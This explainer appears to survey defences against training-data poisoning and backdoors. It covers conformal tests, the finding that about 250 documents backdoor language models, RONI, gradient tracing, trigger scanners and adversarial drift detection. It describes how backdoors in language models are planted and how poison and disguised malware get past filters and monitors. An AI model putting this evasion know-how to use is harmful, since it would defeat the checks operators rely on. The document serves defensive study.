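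By the main theorem, this method can always detect an effective trigger attack, however the attacker devised it and however much computing power they used. The theorem's strength comes largely from its definition of "effective". An attack is effective on an image if the poisoned model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rejects that label. It follows almost immediately that the two models' sets of accepted labels do not overlap. The guarantee does not apply if the poisoned model gives the wrong answer but keeps the true label as a second possibility.

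The proof also assumes that the clean data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their probability. Data that drift, like an email provider's, break this assumption. The labels must come from a finite list, which excludes free text, and the proof covers only attacks that alter existing records, not attacks that add new ones.

The theorem limits how many attacks are missed, but false alarms have to be measured by experiment. For two independent clean datasets, the paper shows that at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of images would be flagged, or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. But a poisoned dataset is usually an altered copy of the clean one, so the two are not independent.

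Esfandiari and colleagues measured both rates on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that neither model had seen in training. These are the results with ε = 0.05 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs:

| Poison share | Attack success | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 0.8% |
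| 1% | 100% | 98.6% | 1.6% |

Detection improves as the attack becomes more effective, as we would expect from the theorem, but this pattern is weaker when the poisoned share of the data is small. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, an attack that poisoned 0.01% of the data succeeded 88% of the time, yet the test missed 27.5% of the poisoned images.

These shares also understate how much poison the model trained on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.01% is five, but the researchers chose different images to poison on each pass through the data, so the model trained on far more than five poisoned images. The detection rates are for new images carrying the trigger, like those an attacker might present to a finished system. The rates may differ for the training records an operator wants to remove, since a model can memorise those.

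The test also worked on Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly changes many images and leaves their labels correct. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of cases and had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

The next table summarizes the main results. None of the attackers in these studies had access to the filter. The false-alarm rates for Furukawa and Oprea and for Al Mamun and colleagues are calculated from other numbers they reported.

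| Poison and filter | Poison share | What the attacker knew | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily modified malware, three models (Dolejš and colleagues) | 6.7% | Public data, similar features | 95.6% | 15.5% |
| Crowdsourced examples, best detector (Furukawa and Oprea) | 2% | Subject of the data | 38.8% | 1.3% |
| Crowdsourced examples, language-model judge (Furukawa and Oprea) | 2% | Subject of the data | 4.1% | 4.6% |
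| Refusals, removal of the high-loss half (Al Mamun and colleagues) | 1% | No details of the model's implementation | 48% | 50% |
| Strings of unrelated words, quality classifier (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Under 0.005% of tokens | Model's architecture and tokenizer | 100% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 images with a patch, conformal test (Esfandiari and colleagues) | 0.1% | Part of the model's architecture | 97.6% | 0.8% |
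| Witches' Brew images, conformal test (Esfandiari and colleagues) | 1.1% | A similar trained model | 91% | 3% |

The rarest poison in the table was the easiest to catch because it read like nonsense. Most of the crowdsourced examples, which were hundreds of times more common, passed the filters.

### The 250-document result

Work on backdoors usually measures poison as a share of the training data, such as the 0.1% that Esfandiari and colleagues cited. Even 0.1% of a large language model's training data is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that bigger models were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found instead that poisoning a bigger model takes nearly the same number of samples as poisoning a smaller one. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

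The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To separate the effects of model size and data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, data size and number of poisoned documents, or 72 models in total.

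Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic explains that the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure during training, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, can be measured reliably only after further fine-tuning.

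The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The backdoor appeared after a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of the amount of clean text in between.

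Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they gave a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

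The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models or more complex behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

The main experiments also had no filter. A quality classifier or a perplexity filter should easily catch a run of several hundred random tokens, much like the poison in *Winter Soldier*. The finding therefore shows how little poison is enough when nothing removes it, and an attacker who faces a filter would have to write more natural text.

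### How rarity affects precision

Suppose an attacker places 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. If a classifier flags 1% of clean documents as gibberish, the number flagged varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so a batch metric would not reveal another 250.

Suppose the operator has a filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. That is better overall than any filter in the table with both rates reported. It flags about 248 of the poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so its precision is about 0.025%, or one poisoned document in every 4,000 flagged. At a minute per document, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to review them all.

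The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.00025%, or two or three clean documents per million, for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. A rate that low is also hard to measure, since a trial on 500 clean items, like the one for the conformal test, cannot distinguish it from a rate a thousand times higher.

Combining filters helps if they make different mistakes. If the operator reviews only documents flagged by two independent filters with these rates, about 245 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones remain, so precision is 2.4%. Requiring a third such filter to agree raises precision to about 71%. Real filters are seldom independent, because all of them may flag the same unusual but clean text, such as a page of poetry or a damaged table. With Dolejš and colleagues' three models, the problem was instead that one did nearly all the detecting.

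Low precision matters much less if nobody has to review the flagged documents. An operator who deletes all of them loses 1% of the clean text and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far below the 100 that failed to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This may be worthwhile for web text, although the lost 1% could include much of the collection's text in rare languages or unusual styles. It is less worthwhile for a malware-detection company, which needs the strange files most, or for a small fine-tuning set of expensive expert answers.

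An attacker can respond to a filter by submitting more poisoned documents. If the filter catches each one with probability d, the attacker needs to submit 250/(1 − d) documents for 250 to survive on average. That is 25,000 documents against a detection rate of 99%, but only about 410 against the best detector in the crowdsourcing tests, whose detection rate was 38.8%. Even 25,000 is just 0.025% of 100 million documents. Writing that many is not hard, but getting them into the training data may be hard. Anthropic argues that access to the data limited attackers more than the number of documents did, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

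Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data. An operator who keeps the original documents can run a better filter over them later and retrain the model without the documents it flags. This advantage is smaller if the attacker can test poison against the same filter in advance, as anyone can with a public quality classifier.

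## Does a poisoned model reveal itself in its own performance?

Poisoned data that gets past the filters helps the attacker only if it changes the model's answers. An operator can therefore look for those changes by testing each new model before release and monitoring its answers afterwards. This works well when the damage is broad, but to find an attack that affects only a few inputs, the operator has to test those inputs.

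### Comparing each model with the last

The simplest release gate runs tonight's model and last night's on the same trusted test set, and holds back the new one if it does clearly worse. Suppose the test set has 5,000 messages and the filter normally gets 95% of them right. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 5,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. An attack then ruins the filter's handling of one kind of message, which makes up 20 of the 5,000. The filter used to get 19 of those 20 right and now gets none. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.38 points, but the same 19 errors are much easier to see in a smaller group:

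| Where the operator measures accuracy | Items | Fall (points) | Standard error (points) | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 5,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| One class | 500 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| The subgroup | 20 | 95 | 4.9 | 19 |

Because both models answer the same questions, the operator can also count the answers that changed. Suppose retraining on clean data usually makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. If these changes are independent, the net change has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 answers, so 19 new errors are well outside normal variation. If retraining usually changes 100 answers each way, the standard deviation is about 14, and 19 new errors are again hard to distinguish from normal variation.

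Testing many subgroups causes false alarms. Suppose the operator divides the test set into 250 groups of 20 and holds the release if any group has six or more errors. A clean model that is 95% accurate on every group would still be held about one time in 12. Raising the threshold to seven errors reduces this to about one in 120, and the operator would still detect an attack that halved a group's accuracy about 96% of the time.

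### Attacks on one subgroup

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added falsely labelled records resembling a chosen subgroup to the training data. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 images, they added as many poisoned records as the subgroup had real ones. The five worst-hit subgroups lost an average of 61.6 percentage points of accuracy, while accuracy on other images fell by about 1.3 points. In a test on census records with two poisoned records for every real one in the subgroup, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

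A model's accuracy is much easier to damage on some groups than on others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work in which the accuracy loss differed by as much as 44% among ten subgroups of the same census data.

The operator's groups may also differ from the attacker's. Jagielski and colleagues defined some subgroups by recorded features, such as race and age, and others by clustering a model's internal representations. The clusters were nearly always easier to damage. On photographs of faces, the worst-hit cluster lost 55.6 points and the worst-hit feature group lost 40. An operator who checks accuracy only by age and country could miss such a cluster, so it makes sense to cluster the test set as well. But the test set may contain no examples from very small clusters, as happened with some clusters when the researchers divided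 the data into 400.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that automatic defences cannot always stop these attacks if the model's predictions for each subgroup are based on that subgroup's own records. If half the records in a subgroup are labelled "safe" and the other half "phishing", nothing in those records shows which half is labelled correctly. The proof doesn't cover defences with human input. The researchers suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might expose the attack, though the operator would still need to know which subgroups to include.

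### When labels arrive late

Measuring accuracy requires labels, which may arrive days after the model's answer or not at all. For example, a spam filter's user can't correct a wrongly blocked message without seeing it, and few people read their spam folders. In the meantime, the operator can track the share of predictions in each class.

Tracking the share of files a model flags as malware can reveal broad damage quickly. If half the incoming files were malicious, the most damaging poison in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment would have reduced that share from about 49% to 43%. With 10,000 files, that is a drop of about 11 standard errors, and it would be visible before anyone had labelled a file.

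Detecting damage that affects only a small group of messages requires tracking block rates for smaller groups, such as individual senders. Suppose the email provider normally blocks 20% of its 10,000 daily messages, and a poisoned filter starts to block all 40 that come from one company. The overall share blocked rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is one standard deviation, while the share of that company's messages that are blocked rises from 0% to 100%.

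A change in the predictions can also come from a change in the mail. To isolate the filter's effect, the operator can run the old and new filters on the same day's messages. Both may block 20% but classify 300 messages differently, with each blocking 150 that the other passes. A person can read those 300 without waiting for labels.

### Reject on Negative Impact

A failed release test doesn't show which records caused the failure. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) tests each record by training the model with and without it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) for SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam.

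For each candidate message Q, they drew a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50 from the existing mail. They trained one filter on T and another on T plus Q, and compared their errors on V. They did this five times and averaged:

impact(Q) = average of [errors on V after training on T and Q − errors on V after training on T]

If the impact is too high, the operator rejects Q. For example, suppose the five filters trained without Q correctly pass 20, 22, 19, 21 and 23 legitimate messages, and the five trained with it pass 12, 15, 13, 12 and 16. Training on Q reduces the number of legitimate messages passed by 7.4 on average. T has to be small because one message can noticeably change a filter trained on 20 others but hardly changes one trained on 10,000.

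Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on dictionary attacks, in which the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the version based on words from online newsgroups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

RONI caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those values separated the two. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. Even with no false alarms among 120 messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.5%, or 250 messages a day at the example provider.

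These attack messages were also very long. When the newsgroup version made up 2% of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator tracking the total number of words per batch would have noticed the attack without training any extra filters.

RONI failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one future message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in the bid. In one experiment, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. RONI failed because training on this spam hardly affects the filter's performance on the validation mail, which doesn't include the bid or much that resembles it.

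A later variant, targeted RONI, helps once the operator knows which message the filter got wrong. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes the procedure. The operator trains many small models that classify that message correctly, adds one suspect record to each model's training data, retrains them, and counts how many now get the message wrong. If the count is too high, the operator rejects the record. The method is useful for investigating an attack but can't prevent the first mistake.

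Both versions test records one at a time, so they can miss records that do harm only in combination. The same paper describes an attack called StingRay that exploits this weakness. The attacker checks that no single poisoned record has a large effect and that the whole set barely lowers the model's general performance. In one test on an Android malware detector, half the attacks succeeded while the detector kept about 99% of its usual F1 score.

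RONI also takes a lot of computation. If the provider reuses the five sets T, it must train five extra models per message, or 50,000 a day for 10,000 daily messages. That may be practical for a filter that counts words in 20 emails, but not for a neural network that takes hours to train. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) adds that RONI can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

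### Estimating the effect without retraining

For large models, researchers estimate a record's effect from gradients instead of retraining. The gradient g(z) of an example z shows how the model's loss on z changes as its weights change. After one small training step of size η on z, the loss on another example v changes by about:

change in loss on v ≈ −η × g(z) · g(v)

If the gradients for a training record z and an output v point the same way, training on z makes the model better at producing v. An operator with examples of bad behaviour can therefore look for training records whose gradients align with those of the examples.

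In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this fast enough for a full fine-tuning dataset. They calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compressed them, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. RONI would have needed about 4.7 million extra training runs.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, which also led the models to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They collected those answers and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients from the answers. Guessing would rank a random insecure example above a random secure one 50% of the time. The method did so 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% with a Qwen model.

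The researchers also scored a large public dataset, using unsafe answers as the target, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak attack and largely kept their abilities. Nobody had planted poison in that dataset, so the result is only indirect evidence about deliberate poisoning. Like targeted RONI, the method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, which an operator doesn't have when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

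### Why backdoors pass ordinary tests

Ordinary test examples lack the trigger. If one message in a million happened to contain it, a test set of 5,000 messages would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. A neural network also usually has enough capacity to learn the backdoor without getting worse at its normal task.

*PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open-weight language models with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned. In each model's most vulnerable setting, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12. Standard benchmark scores fell by at most one point. Bouaziz and colleagues likewise found no significant difference on common benchmarks between their poisoned models and clean ones.

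Poisoned fine-tuning data can raise a model's score, because most of the data still teach the task. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes models that classify security alerts. Two of them scored only 18.0% and 17.3% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on poisoned data raised their scores considerably, but they failed completely on the alerts the attacker had chosen. A check that compared each new model's score with the previous model's would have approved them.

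Testing a model on a public benchmark adds another risk. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that an attacker can hide poison in a benchmark, or in training data offered to improve scores on it. A developer who trains on those data and then judges the model by its benchmark score lets the attacker influence both the training and the test.

Backdoors sometimes have visible side effects. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that some backdoored models gave very different results on tests of truthfulness and that models became easier to jailbreak in general. These tests are worth including in pre-release checks because they require few resources, but a normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

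### Searching for an unknown trigger

An operator who can't guess the trigger may still be able to guess the attacker's aim. For example, an attacker might make a chatbot refuse harmless questions about one political party. The operator can check for this by asking the same 40 questions about every party and comparing the refusals. This works because the party's name is the trigger. The test would not reveal a backdoor that also required a secret phrase.

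An operator with access to the model's weights can search for the trigger itself. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* describes Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that looks for the change needed to make the model classify images of one class as another. Making a clean model classify a dog as a parrot usually takes changes scattered over most of the picture, but if the model has a backdoor, a small sticker may be enough. An attacker can make the search harder by adding correctly labelled images that contain the sticker to the training data.

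Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from a language model without a prompt, in case the model has memorised the trigger and reproduces it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The detection rate is strong, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

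The scanner's basic idea also works less well if the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Another approach compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this comparison detected every backdoor tested. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms. An operator using this test needs clean comparison models for each training recipe, or may mistake a routine change of settings for an attack.

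If these searches find nothing, the operator can still watch for the backdoor in service. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the small draft model that many services run beside a large one to save time. The draft model guesses the next words, and the large model accepts guesses that are consistent with its own predictions. When a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, it accepts fewer guesses. In the main experiments, this method missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries, and most false alarms came from short answers. But if both models have learned the same backdoor, both will produce the malicious answer and the method can miss it. The draft model therefore needs training data that the attacker couldn't reach.

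### After an alarm

The first response is to hold the release and leave the previous model in service. This limits the damage, but the old model catches less spam as spammers change their wording. The gate that fails a clean model one time in 12 would hold back about 30 good releases a year. An attacker who can make models fail the gate at will could also keep an outdated filter running for weeks.

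If the poisoned model is already in service, the operator can roll back to an earlier one, but last night's model may not be early enough. With the CUSUM described earlier, an attack of 20 messages a day runs for 13 days on average before the alarm, so the models from most of those nights contain poison too. If the operator has saved 64 nightly models, and every model after the first failure also fails, a binary search finds that first failure in six tests. The attack may have begun some time before that model, because the damage may not show until enough poison has accumulated. Provenance records can help the operator find earlier contributions from the same accounts.

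The operator then retrains without the suspect data. Applying RONI's test to whole batches takes one retraining per batch instead of several per message, and it can reveal records that do harm only together. But removing a batch of 10,000 messages to get rid of 100 poisoned ones also discards 9,900 good ones. If the provider updates an existing model each night instead of training from scratch, deleting the batch leaves its effect in the weights, so the provider has to restart from a model saved before the poison arrived.

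Removing the poison may not repair the damage. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests, activation clustering found all the poisoned records but also removed about a quarter of the training set. The attacked subgroup was still 18.8 points less accurate than before the attack, compared with 22.2 points without the defence. Accuracy outside the subgroup fell by 3.8 points.

Adjusting the model's thresholds takes less work than retraining, but it can make the model less useful. When Nelson and colleagues reset the SpamBayes thresholds automatically during a dictionary attack, the filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam. But it also marked almost all the real spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

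## Can a monitor tell an attack from ordinary change?

A rise in phishing reports may come from an attacker who wants to corrupt the filter, or from a busy season for phishing. A new product changes the wording of a shop's reviews, and a new malware family changes the files that reach a security company. These ordinary changes move the same metrics as poisoning, so a batch threshold can show that the data have changed but not why.

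If the operator ignores a change in the data, the model becomes stale, but retraining on the new data may train it on poisoned records. Many systems make this choice automatically, using a program called a drift detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) explains that such detectors usually track the classifier's errors and send two signals. After the first, a warning, the system starts storing recent records and training a new classifier on them in the background. If the change continues, the detector sends the second, a drift signal, and the system replaces the old classifier with the new one. An attacker who triggers both signals with poisoned records therefore makes the system adopt a classifier trained on those records.

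### Valid and adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk call natural change "valid drift" and change injected by an attacker "adversarial drift". They divide adversarial drift into two kinds. In an instance-based attack, the attacker submits separate corrupted records, such as messages with false labels. These rarely trigger a drift signal, but they can slow the model's adaptation to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned records resemble one another and form a believable new pattern, like the near-copies sharing one false label that get past a nearest-neighbour filter. They can trigger a false drift signal or cancel out the model's adaptation to a real change happening at the same time.

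Their own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each record and its label into a hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct them. The reconstruction error for a record with features x and label indicators y is:

R = √(Σ(x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ(y_k − ỹ_k)²)

Here x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed values. The error is small for records like those the network has trained on. The program averages R over groups of 25 to 100 records and fits a line through the recent averages to find their trend. It then tests statistically whether the trend in one group helps predict the trend in the next, and signals drift if the trend does not help.

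Because the network keeps learning from the stream, poisoned data could corrupt the detector too. Two additions limit this. One reduces how much records with extreme errors affect each update. The other gives every input feature a noise model and a switch, so the network can ignore a value that looks corrupted.

This design does not detect intent. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that valid drift becomes more common as the stream goes on, while poison comes and goes and usually makes up a small share of the data. That is often reasonable, but a new scam that reaches ten customers a day also makes up a small share at first. If an attacker could supply a large share of the data for weeks, the poison would look like valid drift.

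They tested the detector on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, each with between one million and 9.6 million records. They either gave 5–25% of the records false labels or inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records. The table gives scores averaged over the 12 streams, calculated from the paper's figures for fully labelled data.

| Drift detector | Separate false labels | Coherent groups |
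|---|---|---|
| EDDM (weakest of five older detectors) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| WSTD (strongest of the five) | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Robust Boltzmann machine | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The paper's formula defines the scores as the share of performance that the classifier loses under attack, so lower scores should be better. But the paper ranks the highest scores first, and the scores fit its conclusions only if they measure the share of performance that the classifier keeps.

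The coherent groups did more damage with far fewer poisoned records. One hundred groups of 250 records total 25,000, at most 2.5% of any stream. Korycki and Krawczyk write that under these attacks, the classifiers paired with the older detectors ended up doing worse than random guessing. Without the two additions, the new detector did only slightly better than the older ones, so most of its advantage came from limiting the influence of odd records.

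These experiments measured how well the classifier withstood poisoning, so they give no detection rate for attacks and no false-alarm rate for natural change. The poison was also random or machine-generated, not designed to defeat this detector. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that data can drift in patterns that commonly used drift detectors miss. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested EDDM on models for networks of connected devices, using false labels and injected noise. The number of drift signals varied widely with the classifier, the kind of attack and the amount of poison, so it is a poor guide to whether an attack is under way.

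### Drift that depends on the deployed model

Natural drift does not depend on which model the operator uses. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that an attacker who wants to evade a classifier first probes it, then changes only the malicious records, in whatever way gets them past it. The resulting drift therefore depends on the classifier. Their work concerns inputs to a finished model, not poisoned training data, but it suggests a way for an operator to prepare for the attacker's response.

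One way to detect an attack is to split the features between two models, one that answers users and one that stays hidden. Suppose legitimate messages come from known senders and contain no links, while malicious ones come from unknown senders and contain links. If the visible model checks only the sender, an attacker who probes it learns to forge a known sender but has no reason to remove the link. The visible model then accepts the message, but the hidden model, which checks for links, rejects it. If the visible model had checked both features, the attacker would have learned to imitate both, and the message would have looked exactly like a legitimate one.

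The operator tracks how often the models disagree:

PD_t = λ × PD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × Dis_t

Dis_t is 1 if the models disagree on record t and 0 if they agree, and λ, which is just below 1, determines how slowly old records lose weight in the average. If PD moves more than three standard deviations from its value on the training data, the operator pays for labels on the next few hundred records. If accuracy on those records has fallen, the operator retrains both models.

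Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. Each stream had 20,000 records, and the main attack started halfway through. The table compares their method with a model that never changes, a method that needs a label for every record, and an earlier method that counts the records a classifier is uncertain about.

| Data | Never retrained | Every record labelled | Uncertain records counted | Two models compared |
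|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 96.5% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 92.9% |

The two-model method needed labels for only 2.5% of the records. Counting uncertain records failed because the simulated attacker had discarded every attack that a classifier might be uncertain about.

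This is strong evidence that a hidden model helps against an attacker who can probe only the visible one, but weaker evidence that the method can separate attacks from natural change, because the legitimate records in these streams never drifted. A new kind of legitimate message could also make the models disagree. The operator could then check the labels to see whether the change had hurt accuracy, but this would not distinguish an attack from natural drift, which can also hurt accuracy.

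### When analysts inspect the strangest files

A security company can let people decide which changes are malicious, but people can inspect only a few files, so the company uses a drift detector to choose the files that look least like the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether an attacker can fool the malware classifier and the drift detector at the same time.

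They studied two detectors. CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the file's features from it. Training also pushes malicious and benign files apart in the compressed space. For each class, CADE finds the centroid, which is the average position of that class's training files, and the median distance m of those files from it. A new file at distance d gets the score:

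anomaly = |d − m| / (b × m)

With the constant b set to 1 for simplicity, a file at distance 8 from the benign centroid, where the median is 2, scores 3. CADE takes the lowest score over all classes, so a file counts as drifted only if it fits none of them.

Transcendent gives each file a p-value for each class, as in the conformal test described earlier. It measures how well a file fits a class by the distance from a decision boundary between malicious and benign files, then computes:

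score = p(predicted class) × (1 − highest p-value for any other class)

A file with p-values of 0.60 for "benign" and 0.10 for "malicious" scores 0.54. A file with p-values of 0.05 and 0.02 scores 0.049. Low scores mean drift, so the second file is much more likely to reach an analyst.

In most of the experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files in a month's supply of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android files, and blocked any malware among them. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass the classifier as benign and stay out of the 500.

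The attacker knew 10% of the company's original training data and used it to build substitute models. They used these models to search for one pattern of changes that would disguise any malicious file. They could only add to a file, since removing anything might break it. One version of the search used a substitute classifier and pushed files towards a "benign" classification. Another used a substitute autoencoder and pushed files towards the benign centroid.

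Against the classifier alone, bigger changes evaded detection more often. In the version with the substitute classifier, changes of up to a quarter of each adjustable feature's range got 77.7% of Windows malware past the company's classifier, and changes of up to three quarters got all of it through. On Android, changing 50 features evaded the classifier 72.1% of the time, and changing 500 raised that to 98.9%.

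With CADE, however, making already large changes even larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. The classifier labeled these files benign with high confidence, but their combinations of features were unlike anything in the training data, so they were far from both centroids and went to an analyst. Success fell faster for attackers who had used a substitute classifier, because their search did not account for distance from the benign centroid.

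Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes, because a file can lie far from ordinary benign files and also far from the decision boundary on the benign side. CADE flags such a file as unusual, while Transcendent accepts it as clearly benign. Transcendent was weaker still on Windows files when it used the malware classifier's own internal representation, which had not been trained to keep the two classes far apart.

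An operator can reasonably conclude that a drift detector should measure something different from what the classifier measures. But the attackers in this study optimised against only one substitute model at a time. An adaptive attacker could search for changes that get past both a classifier and an autoencoder, or keep the changes too small for CADE to detect.

Yang and colleagues also compared each disguised file with genuine files from the month, so they didn't test a flood of files from an attacker. An attacker could use up all the inspections by submitting 500 harmless but very strange files, like the chaff described earlier.

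### Retraining on the flagged files

Companies often add the most drifted files to the training data because the model has had the least training on files like them. This gives an attacker another way to get files into the training data, since the detector will select a harmless file if it looks strange enough.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern of changes to benign programs and uploads them to a platform where the company collects files. An analyst correctly labels them benign. The retrained classifier can then associate the pattern with benign files, and the attacker adds the same pattern to malware. This is correct-label poison, so checking the labels doesn't remove it.

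The table gives the share of disguised malware that passed the classifier before and after poisoning, for patterns found with a substitute classifier. The researchers added 1,000 poisoned Windows files or 4,000 poisoned Android files.

| Pattern | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, changes up to 0.25 of the range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, changes up to 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
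| Windows, changes up to the full range | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning therefore helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With the largest changes on Windows, the pattern had a 100% success rate with as few as 100 poisoned files, but it had the same success rate with none.

Adding more poisoned files could reduce the attacker's success against the classifier and an autoencoder-based detector together. To reconstruct each poisoned file accurately, the autoencoder has to keep them apart in its compressed space. Room near the benign centroid is limited, so the autoencoder moves files with the pattern further out. In one Windows test, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of disguised malware from the benign centroid from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger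 autoencoder and the same kind of attack, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so an operator can't rely on this crowding to expose the attack.

The experiment also added only poisoned files during retraining, which isolates their effect but gives the attacker more influence than usual. In practice, poisoned files would compete with genuinely new software for selection.

Closer human inspection may not help much. *SAGE* (2026) reports that, across 16 attacks, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples in which the attacker altered features but left the labels correct. If an altered record looks normal to an expert, the operator needs evidence from outside the record.

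### Comparing sources

Provenance can supply that evidence. Suppose the email provider's 10,000 daily messages come equally from 20 networks, and phishing reports rise by 95. Across the whole batch, this is a rise of 4.4 standard deviations, whatever the cause. If a phishing campaign has reached everyone, each network has about five extra reports, a rise of about one standard deviation. If one network produced all 95, its count rises by about 19 standard deviations and the other networks' counts are unchanged.

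A change in one source can still be innocent. A company may have hired a thousand people, or a sensor may have received new software. But the operator now knows whom to ask, and can hold back that source's data while the model keeps training on the rest.

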